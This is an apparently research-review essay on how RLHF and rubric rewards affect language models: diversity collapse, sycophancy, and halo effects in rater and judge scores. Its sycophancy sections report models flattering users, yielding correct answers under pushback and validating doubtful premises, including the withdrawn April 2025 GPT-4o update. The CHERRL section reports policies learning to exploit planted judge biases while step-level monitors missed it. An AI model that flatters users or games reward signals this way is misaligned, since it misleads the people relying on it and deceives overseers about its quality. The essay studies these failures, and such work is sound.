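In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) took a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to summarize Reddit posts by imitating examples, and trained it further with reinforcement learning on a reward model of human preferences. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the model before and after this step. The later model wrote better summaries, but its summaries of the same post were much less diverse in both n-grams and embeddings. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which suggests that the model had moved toward one general style.

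A third measure, which counts how often answers contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. The team also found no meaningful loss of diversity in models that followed general instructions, possibly because the measures work poorly on long answers.

When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the diversity of summaries of the same post fell further, even though the formula implies that a stronger KL penalty should keep the policy closer to its starting point and preserve variety. The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a network unable to represent that policy will collapse when β is small, because even a slight advantage in the share of valid answers eventually outweighs staying close to the base model. That explains collapse under a weak penalty, but not why diversity fell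 further under a stronger one.

Reinforcement learning isn't always the main cause of lost diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3, also with 7 billion parameters, through its training stages. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's. In the first stage the model imitates example answers, and in the second, called DPO, it learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers.

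| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came before reinforcement learning began. The Think version had learned from the answers of just two other models, which is a plausible reason for its steep early drop. (The Instruct version started from the Think version after its first stage, so the rows aren't independent.)

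These averages hide a large loss on a task that the reward covered. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. On stories, models trained only with reinforcement learning kept almost all of their variety, but they won only about half of their comparisons with the base model. No reward covered stories, so there was little reason for their variety or quality to change.

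Judges preferred the Think and Instruct versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But the effective number of different stories among 16 attempts, calculated from embeddings, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. In the Think version, embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while the n-gram measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so a developer who used the n-gram measure would have concluded that the stories had become more diverse.

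None of this training used rubrics, and direct evidence about rubrics is thin. In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) modified rubric training so that, early on, the policy also writes some answers with up to five frequently missed criteria as hints. The policy learns from those answers only if they score above its average without hints, and the hints stop later in training. A model that judged creative-writing answers in sets of six rated the trained 4-billion-parameter policy's sets 5.8% more diverse than the base model's. Rubric training therefore doesn't have to reduce diversity, at least with this modification and by this judge's standard.

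### Lost variety and lost errors

A model that gets a problem wrong in ten different ways is more diverse than one that gets it right every time, so a drop in diversity can simply mean that a model makes fewer mistakes. To separate this effect from a loss of diversity among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and measured diversity twice, once among all answers and once among only the correct ones.

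The result varied widely by task. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained among correct answers. The figure was 57–64% in mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests. By this measure, most of the variety those models lost on the programming tests was among wrong programs.

Variety among correct answers has practical value. One way to get a more reliable answer is to sample many and take the most common one, which works better if the samples don't all repeat the same mistake. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The model whose correct answers were twice as diverse gained 15% from this voting, while the other gained 7%.

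Some evidence suggests that useful variety can survive training or even grow. Karouzos and colleagues report that *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that models trained on preferences retain more diversity among high-quality answers. In their own study, even the trained models' stories contradicted each other more than they implied each other, which suggests that the plots differed. But this measure can't distinguish a real range of viewpoints from incoherence.

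### Variety that a prompt can bring back

A trained model may still be able to write answers that it rarely gives. To draw these out, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer. Across poems, stories and jokes, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as an ordinary prompt did, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

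The probabilities may not be the important part of this prompt. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request to list all the answers, on simple questions with many valid answers. With GPT-4o and a limit of 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the valid ones and the request with probabilities covered 87.2%. With Llama 8B, the request with probabilities covered about one percentage point more than the plain request.

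Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request for a metaphor, for instance by telling the model to avoid what most language models would write. Among answers that a model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used can't solve the loss of diversity on their own. That conclusion is too broad, because they tested only one such change, switching off the model's written reasoning. Prompting for variety is another, but it helps only users who know to ask for it or whose provider adds the request for them.

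### Rewarding a group of answers

The direct remedy during training is to let the reward depend on several answers to the same prompt. GRPO already samples answers in groups, so this needs no change to the sampling. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method from 2025 that multiplies each answer's ordinary reward by a measure of its distance from the others in its group:

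reward of answer i = quality of i × average distance of i from the other answers

Suppose 15 of 16 metaphors use the river, with a quality of 0.9, and one uses the thief, with a quality of 0.8. The distance is 1 between different metaphors and 0 between copies. Each river metaphor then gets a reward of 0.9 × 1/15 = 0.06, and the thief metaphor gets 0.8. Training makes the thief more common until the two rewards are equal. In a large group, this happens when about 53% of the metaphors use the river.

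The policy gives up some quality for this, averaging 0.85 instead of the 0.90 it would get by always writing about the river. That loss seems acceptable for a metaphor, but it grows quickly when the alternatives are bad. If the second answer had a quality of only 0.3, the policy would still give it a quarter of the time, and average quality would drop to 0.75. *Using Reward Uncertainty* notes a similar loss in a 2026 method that also multiplies reward by diversity, where the policy that is best under the combined reward no longer maximizes the original reward.

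A different approach starts from disagreement about what is good. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people per example and found that reward models and judges matched human ratings less well on answers that divided people. Suppose one reader gives the river metaphor 0.9 and the thief metaphor 0.6, and another reader gives the reverse. Each answer averages 0.75 across the two readers, so any set of two answers does too. But if each reader can choose a favorite from the set, a set with both metaphors is worth 0.9, while a set with two rivers is still worth 0.75. Whether the reward favors variety therefore depends on how it combines the scores. *Using Reward Uncertainty* observes that averaging over the set gives back an ordinary weighted sum, the kind most itemized rewards use.

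In mathematics, it may be possible to reward variety without losing accuracy. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that gives a bonus to final answers that have been rare so far or are rare in the current batch, and reports that it reduces collapse and improves accuracy. Trying unusual answers during training can lead a policy to correct solutions it would otherwise miss, whereas in the metaphor example there was nothing better to find.

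A diversity reward is also a proxy, so it has the weaknesses of whatever measure it uses. According to *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), existing methods reward variety as measured by likelihood, embedding distance or token overlap, and most of this work is on mathematics. A policy rewarded for low token overlap could raise its score by rewording the same solution.

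## Sycophancy that raters and judges score as quality

A made-up paragraph can survive training because no criterion covers it. But raters and judges often like sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, so a flattering answer may score higher than a candid one on a listed quality such as helpfulness. Wang and Huang's theory of neglected qualities also predicts sycophancy, but raters who like flattery encourage it more directly.

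Sycophancy is usually subtler than agreeing that the earth is flat. A model may call a weak business plan impressive, drop a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason, or offer tips for dealing with a sister the user calls unreasonable without asking whether she is. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of eight models, groups many such cases under social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's "face", or desired self-image. It found that models protect users' face far more often than people do.

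Some sycophancy can't be detected from a single answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 1,591 disputes from a Reddit forum, each told once from each side. A model that tells both parties they did nothing wrong has contradicted itself, although each reply may look reasonable on its own.

### How agreement earns points

Suppose a base model flatters the person who wrote the business plan in 20% of its answers and criticizes the plan candidly in the rest. Raters score both kinds of answer the same for correctness and coherence, but give flattery 3.2 for helpfulness and criticism 3.0. With the HelpSteer2 weights, flattery gets a reward 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13 higher. If the KL penalty has a weight β of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.13/0.05) = 13.5, which raises its share from 20% to 77%. Average helpfulness rises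 from 3.04 to 3.15 and the other two scores stay the same, so a developer would see a small improvement and no drawback.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule for prompts that convey a false belief. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If the base model endorses the belief in a share p of its answers, then under the best policy

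change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the endorsing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. When the KL penalty is strong, the direction of the change depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward.

When the penalty is weak, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correcting answer earns 0, while nine in ten endorsing answers earn −0.1 and the tenth earns 0.5. Endorsing answers then average −0.04, which is less than correcting answers earn. With a penalty strength of β = 1, the share of answers that endorse falls from 20% to 19.7%, but with β = 0.1 it rises to 79%. A developer who compared only the average rewards would wrongly conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

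Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps between the two kinds of answer were common and shifted behavior in every configuration they tested. Because of the factor p(1 − p), training can't amplify an answer that the base model never gives.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

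OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reward combines many signals, covering matters such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

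OpenAI didn't publish the weight it gave each signal, but an example with invented numbers can illustrate how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.1 lower than a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.3 higher. If the signals are weighted 0.9 and 0.1, the flattering answer scores 0.06 lower overall, but if they are weighted 0.7 and 0.3, it scores 0.02 higher.

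The update passed most of its checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test sets, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI's trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one was hardly an independent check on a reward based on thumbs ratings. If people like flattery, a flattering model will do well in such a trial.

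Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. None of the evaluations used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while and were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the model because of its good quantitative results, despite the concerns of a few testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

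The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the earlier version. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioral problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some volunteers try new models early. These measures help catch a sycophantic model after training. OpenAI also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, which would affect the training signal.

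OpenAI reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so its account of the cause is an informed guess. There is stronger evidence that its tests missed the problem, because the company launched the model and then had to withdraw it.

### What raters choose and what they write

Evidence that raters favor agreement goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). According to Yang and colleagues, the paper found that people and reward models often prefer well-written sycophantic answers. Sharma's team also analyzed existing preference data, where answers that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

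A later dataset seems to suggest the opposite. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had the HelpSteer2 raters choose the better of two answers and explain the choice in writing. They then used a language model to check whether each of about 6,600 explanations discussed any of 24 factors from Sharma's study. Only 1.4% discussed a sycophantic factor, mostly whether an answer matched the prompt's writing style. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs came up in 0.3%, and agreement with implied beliefs in 0.03%.

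Wang and colleagues credit the guidance they gave raters, which emphasized substance and included an instruction to prefer an answer that pushes back on a false premise. The guidance may well have helped, but people don't always know or report why they prefer something. A rater who enjoys an agreeable answer may just write that it was more helpful, and 77.5% of the explanations discussed helpfulness.

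The 0.3% is also a share of all explanations, including those for prompts in which the user expresses no opinion. If 5% of prompts contained an opinion, 0.3% of all explanations would be 6% of the explanations for those prompts. The raters were also judging other people's conversations, so the flattery wasn't aimed at them. ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up are judging replies to their own ideas and may be much easier to please.

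Checking that raters agree doesn't remove a bias they share. For each pair of answers, HelpSteer2-Preference kept the three most similar judgments and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. But if most raters slightly prefer agreeable answers, the filter keeps their judgments and may discard those of the one rater who doesn't. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes the same point about biases that come from shared working conditions.

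### Sycophancy before preference training

Raters may also get too much of the blame for sycophancy. Yang and colleagues measured it throughout the training of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. The table averages their results over the three models. For agreement with opinions, 50% is neutral.

| Test | After pretraining | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
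|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under pushback | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Social sycophancy | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in social sycophancy came while the models were learning to imitate example answers. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In Olmo 3, the largest increase in agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model can therefore become more sycophantic without being trained on raters' preferences.

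Some scores had little room to rise. SmolLM3 already agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time after imitation training, so preference training could have added at most 8.2 points. That limit doesn't explain the pushback results, where scores were far below the maximum and preference training lowered them in two of the three models.

Many of the example answers were written by language models that had themselves gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy that looks like a product of imitation may have come from the raters whose preferences trained those earlier models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but can't trace it, because the developers of the source models don't publish their training data. They also found that, in all three families, the preferred answers in the training data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, as measured by the models'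 internal activity. Preference data therefore does seem to push models toward sycophancy, but the models have already learned it by that stage.

### Biases planted in a judge

In rubric training the rater is usually a language model, which can have preferences of its own. Wang and colleagues, whose policy lost medical skill when self-praise earned a bonus, ran that experiment in CHERRL, an environment they released in June 2026 for planting known biases in a judge. The reward is

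reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if a second judge finds the favored feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. Because the team records the two parts separately, it can tell when the policy starts collecting the bonus instead of improving its answers.

They planted four biases in the judge, one at a time, and trained on medical prompts and on instruction-following prompts. The biases favored four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the favored feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

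| Prompts | Favored feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

For both kinds of prompt, a higher odds ratio went with an earlier start. A plausible explanation is that training on good answers also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them. Six runs are too few to be conclusive, but the order stayed the same when the team changed the size of the bonus.

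CHERRL doesn't test sycophancy directly, because none of the planted biases is agreement with the user. But it does suggest that a policy would quickly find a bias toward agreement. If users are right more often than not, answers that agree with them will usually be correct, and training will reinforce agreeing along with the correct content.

The bonus for blessings, the closest of the four to simple niceness, did damage that didn't show up on a general test. After training, the policy with the bonus scored 4.2 points lower on HealthBench than the one without it, and barely higher than before training. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers to general prompts, the policy scored 10.7 with the bonus and 10.6 without it.

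Monitors that examined each step by itself missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. An automated investigator that compared early and late answers did better. Without access to the separate scores, it placed the start of the exploitation within 16 steps of the reference point in five of the six runs.

Judges can also reward self-praise when no one has deliberately introduced that bias. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a rubric judge can give high scores to answers that merely claim to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. The paper measures this effect by regrading such answers with a judge that must quote supporting text and is told not to reward the claims alone.

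### Adding a criterion against sycophancy

The obvious repair is to put resistance to flattery and pressure into the reward. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, did this with five separate scores and GRPO. They paired each question with two texts that supported opposite answers, and added claims of authority in favor of one answer, at three levels of strength. One score compares the policy's answer under this pressure with an answer to the same question and text without it:

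pressure resistance = 1 − probability that the two answers contradict each other

The other scores reward answers that follow the supplied text and take the position it supports, and penalize answers that echo the asserted opinion or hedge. Answers in mathematics and physics are also scored for factual correctness.

The training helped with some kinds of sycophancy that it hadn't covered. When a prompt suggested a wrong answer, the rate of sycophancy fell by 15 to 17 points in all five models tested, but remained between 53% and 64%. On the ELEPHANT tests, the policy became 11 to 18 points less likely to validate users emotionally or to avoid giving direct guidance. But it accepted doubtful framings as readily as before and was no better at moral judgments such as the two-sided disputes.

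Mohsin and colleagues explain that these last two forms require a model to challenge a premise, not to resist a claim of authority. A model can also get a perfect pressure score while accepting a doubtful premise contained in the question. If it accepts the premise both with and without pressure, its two answers agree, and the score counts only that agreement.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more limited correction, a penalty on agreement just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the base model's level. In the business-plan example, a penalty of 0.13 would hold flattery at 20%. The penalty would not reduce flattery that the base model had already learned.

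### Current models and the cost of candor

Recent models remain sycophantic under sustained pressure. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user presses for a preferred answer over five messages. A judge counted a conversation as a failure if, for example, the model gave way without new evidence or offered praise that the facts didn't support. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The team had drafted two versions of each scenario and, when only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, kept that one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is one of the eight models, so its rate (42.3%) is probably inflated, and the others may be too. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a rubric applied only to first replies would have missed nearly all of them.

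The judge separately checked whether the model acknowledged users' feelings accurately and respected their choices. The table shows two models under three system prompts: an ordinary one, one that told the models to put accuracy first, and one that asked for both accuracy and warmth.

| Model | System prompt | Sycophancy failures | Failures to respond to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
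| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

All eight models became less sycophantic when told to put accuracy first, but all eight also became colder. A test of sycophancy alone would have shown only the improvement. Four of the models were also given a prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth, which avoided most of the loss of warmth, although the team had tuned that prompt against the same rules the judge applied.

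Pulipaka and colleagues point out that ELEPHANT can count justified sympathy as sycophancy, so part of the improvement that Mohsin and colleagues reported in its validation score may be a loss of warmth.

A policy trained on the same instructions might behave differently from a model given them in a system prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using their judge as a reward, because a policy would learn to satisfy that judge's interpretation of ten rules.

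## Evidence that separate attribute scores follow one general impression

A rater who enjoys an agreeable answer may also rate it as more correct and better organized than it is. Psychologists call this influence of an overall impression on separate ratings the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites work on it in human raters going back to 1920. Scores can also rise together because an accurate answer is often clear and thorough too. In both cases the scores share a common component, the general-quality signal, and a reward with many attributes may measure little else.

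### Human ratings

The table shows the correlations Wang and colleagues reported between people's ratings of helpfulness and their ratings of the other four attributes in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
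| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

In HelpSteer2, the ratings for helpfulness and correctness are nearly the same. The reported figures imply that the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.43 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some overlap is unavoidable, because an answer's overall helpfulness depends partly on whether its facts are correct.

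Wang and colleagues suggest that the correlation rose because nearly all the newer answers are coherent, so factual accuracy determines how helpful an answer is. The newer answers also come from a wider range of models, and their helpfulness ratings are more spread out (a standard deviation of 1.27, up from 0.98). When answers vary more in quality, small gaps between an answer's two ratings lower the correlation less. With gaps as large as in HelpSteer, the wider spread alone would have raised the correlation from 0.853 to about 0.91. Most of the increase may therefore reflect real differences between answers.

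Raters who score an answer too high on helpfulness also seem to score it too high on correctness. After filtering, two people's helpfulness ratings of the same answer agreed at 0.79, where 1 is perfect, and so did their correctness ratings. By a standard formula, the average of three such ratings has a reliability of about 0.92. If errors on the two attributes were independent, the averages could correlate at no more than about 0.92, but they correlate at 0.943. This calculation is rough, and shared errors need not come from a halo effect. For example, a rater who overlooks a wrong dose will overrate both the correctness and the helpfulness of the answer.

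Verbosity and complexity scores do not follow the general impression, probably because they describe an answer without measuring how good it is. A long answer, for example, may or may not be helpful. Coherence is a measure of quality, but its scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, so they had little room to vary.

### Judges

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found an even stronger overlap in language-model judges. On Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions, four judges compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. One of the judges was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues used to compute rewards. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, so ranking by one criterion usually gave almost the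 same order as ranking by another.

The judges were instructed not to mix the criteria, but the criteria overlapped as written. Correctness included following any request about style or formatting, and according to the instructions, short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. The models compared also ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. A model that weak loses on almost every criterion, so even a judge with no halo effect would produce correlated scores.

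In an older paper, *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) collected about 12,000 individual judgments by GPT-4o on the same benchmark and applied factor analysis to them. This method looks for a few hidden factors that could explain the correlations among many scores. A criterion's loading on a factor is roughly its correlation with that factor. The team found three factors and named them.

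| Criterion | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.839 | 0.359 | −0.308 |
| Correctness | 0.809 | 0.574 | 0.103 |
| Style | 0.805 | 0.332 | −0.327 |
| Conciseness | −0.103 | −0.023 | 0.598 |
| Safety | 0.097 | 0.179 | −0.020 |

The correlation that the factors imply between two criteria is found by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. This gives 0.85 between correctness and completeness, 0.90 between completeness and style, and −0.28 between completeness and conciseness. The scores for correctness, completeness and style therefore largely rise and fall together, while those for conciseness and safety do not follow them. Safety may differ only because few of these questions raise a safety issue.

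Scores on different criteria correlate more strongly when they are averaged for each model than when they are compared answer by answer. In the same 2024 study, models' style scores correlated with their overall scores at 0.999, averaged over four judges, and their safety scores at 0.73, even though safety was nearly independent of the other criteria in single judgments. Averaging over hundreds of questions hides the cases in which a judge distinguishes between two criteria. GRPO compares one policy's answers to the same prompt, so correlations between models probably overstate the overlap that matters for training.

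The general impression also seems to depend more on tone than on facts. When the 2024 team changed one important fact in each of a strong model's answers, the model's overall score fell by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone, with instructions to keep the factual claims, lowered the score by 96%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a single altered fact is much easier to miss than a sarcastic tone throughout, but a factual error is usually the more serious fault.

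### Do verdicts follow the criteria?

The 2025 study introduced two measures for checking a judge against its own rubric. The first, schematic adherence, is the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its criterion scores can explain. Feuer and colleagues fitted the equation

overall verdict = β₀ + Σ βⱼ × (score on criterion j) + error

along with a second version that adds squares and products of the scores, and took whichever fit better. The table shows what remained unexplained.

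| Judge | Unexplained variation in verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

High adherence doesn't rule out a halo effect. A judge would have nearly perfect adherence if it copied one impression into every score or if it weighed five independent criteria by a fixed rule. Low adherence is harder to explain. DeepSeek-R1, which has low adherence, may give criterion scores that share a common component, but that component doesn't decide its verdicts.

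Part of the unexplained variation may come from the method. Judges were told to choose weights to suit each question, which a single equation can't capture, although the choice of weights matters little when criteria correlate this closely. The software also failed to extract scores from 13–17% of DeepSeek-R1's judgments without reasoning and treated those as ties. These problems can hardly account for all of the unexplained 87–91%. But once the benchmark turns the verdicts into a ranking of models, the criteria explain 99.8% of the variation.

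The second measure, psychometric validity, estimates whether a judge applies each criterion consistently and keeps it distinct from the others:

validity = (1 − φ) × (½ × consistency + ½ × distinctness)

Here φ is the share of judgments in which the judge gave no usable score. Consistency is Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of how well scores on different questions agree, rescaled so that 0.70 becomes 0 and 0.95 becomes 1. Distinctness combines two numbers by their harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low:

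- The cross-loading ratio divides a criterion's loading on its own factor by its largest loading on any other. A ratio of 1 counts as no separation and a ratio of 2 as full separation.
- The heterotrait-monotrait ratio compares correlations between criteria with correlations within them. At 0.85 or above, it contributes 0.

Suppose a criterion has an alpha of 0.90, a cross-loading ratio of 1.5 and a heterotrait-monotrait ratio of 0.68. The rescaled values are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Distinctness is then 0.29 and validity is 0.54, if no scores are missing. If the heterotrait-monotrait ratio rises to 0.85, distinctness drops to 0, but validity is still 0.40. A criterion that a judge cannot tell from the others can therefore receive up to half of the maximum validity score, because scores that follow a steady general impression are also consistent.

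Correctness, completeness and style had alphas of about 0.90 or higher but only moderate distinctness. Safety did worse, largely because GPT-3.5-Turbo gave no usable safety score in a third of its judgments. Conciseness had high validity, partly because judges mostly ignored it in their overall verdicts.

### Attributes inside a reward model

Attribute heads trained on correlated ratings should produce correlated scores. Suppose developers use least squares to fit a helpfulness head and a correctness head on the same frozen network and the same answers. The difference between the two heads' weights then exactly equals the weights of a head fitted to the difference between the two ratings. In HelpSteer2 the two ratings differ little, and part of the difference is noise, so the training data contains little that would make the heads differ.

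Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, looked for overlap between attributes inside two 8-billion-parameter reward models, ArmoRM and the single-score model Skywork. Nadaf represented helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity as directions in each network's internal activity and measured the cosine between each pair. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for random directions in a space this large. The cosines ranged from 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork and from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM. Nadaf calls ArmoRM's directions less aligned, but this is true only at the lower end of its range.

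A second comparison showed a clearer difference between the models. For each attribute, Nadaf listed the ten network components that contributed most to the reward on pairs of answers testing that attribute. The overlap between two lists (the number of components on both, divided by the number on at least one) was 82–100% in Skywork and 43–67% in ArmoRM. Nadaf sees ArmoRM's lower overlap as a sign that a model with many heads uses somewhat different parts for different attributes.

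Neither result is strong evidence about ArmoRM's 19 heads. The directions come from contrasting answers, and an answer that is better in one way is often better in others, so some alignment is likely even in a network that keeps the attributes separate. The software also averages ArmoRM's heads into one direction by default, so the component lists probably don't describe separate heads. The samples were small, with 200 pairs for each attribute except verbosity, which had 95. Some of the library's other tests used only one to three pairs. The components' contributions also did not predict what happened when Nadaf swapped components between answers. The average rank correlation was −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM, based on a single pair per attribute.

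A newer reward model suggests that a shared network can keep its attribute scores partly separate. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained five heads on one frozen network to score accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context, using training scores from two language models. They then damaged answers one attribute at a time, and each head's score fell most when the damage targeted its own attribute. Each head's scores also correlated best with the training scores for its own attribute. The team concludes that the network "disentangles" the five criteria, which goes too far. If damage to accuracy lowered the accuracy score by 1.0 and the other four by 0.8, the accuracy head would pass this test, although most of the drop would be common to all five scores.

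### Halo effect or real quality?

A high correlation between attribute scores can't by itself show whether raters confuse the attributes or good answers really are good in several ways. Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *LLM Judges as Raters*, registering the hypotheses and analysis before having 12 judges score 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies. The raw correlations between competencies were 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges and 0.64 for the human scores. Sunkavalli warns that such correlations mostly reflect writers' real ability and are not evidence of a halo effect on their own.

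The study therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty, and measured halo as the correlation between the prediction errors on different competencies. For example, if the model predicts 120 points on all five competencies for two essays, and a judge gives the first essay 160 on everything and the second 80 on everything, the errors are +40 and −40. The judge is not lenient or harsh on average, but the errors move together across the competencies. The correlation averaged 0.26 for the judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

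The planned comparison put the judges slightly above trained human raters, but the two groups had graded different essays with different rubrics. Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score two sets of English essays on the same traits the human raters scored.

| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

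No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because this check was made after the planned result was known and the measure is unstable. The same human raters' halo values ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model was fitted only to human scores, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when the judges' scores were included.

That instability probably favors the judges. With 11 judges and two humans, the model's estimate of an essay's quality comes mostly from the judges. If they share a mistaken impression of an essay, the model will treat it as the essay's real quality and count a human's different impression as halo. Judges do tend to share impressions. In tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, automated judges agreed with one another more than with human labels on all seven sets of graded criteria. On HelpSteer2 answers, their average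 agreement was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the human ratings.

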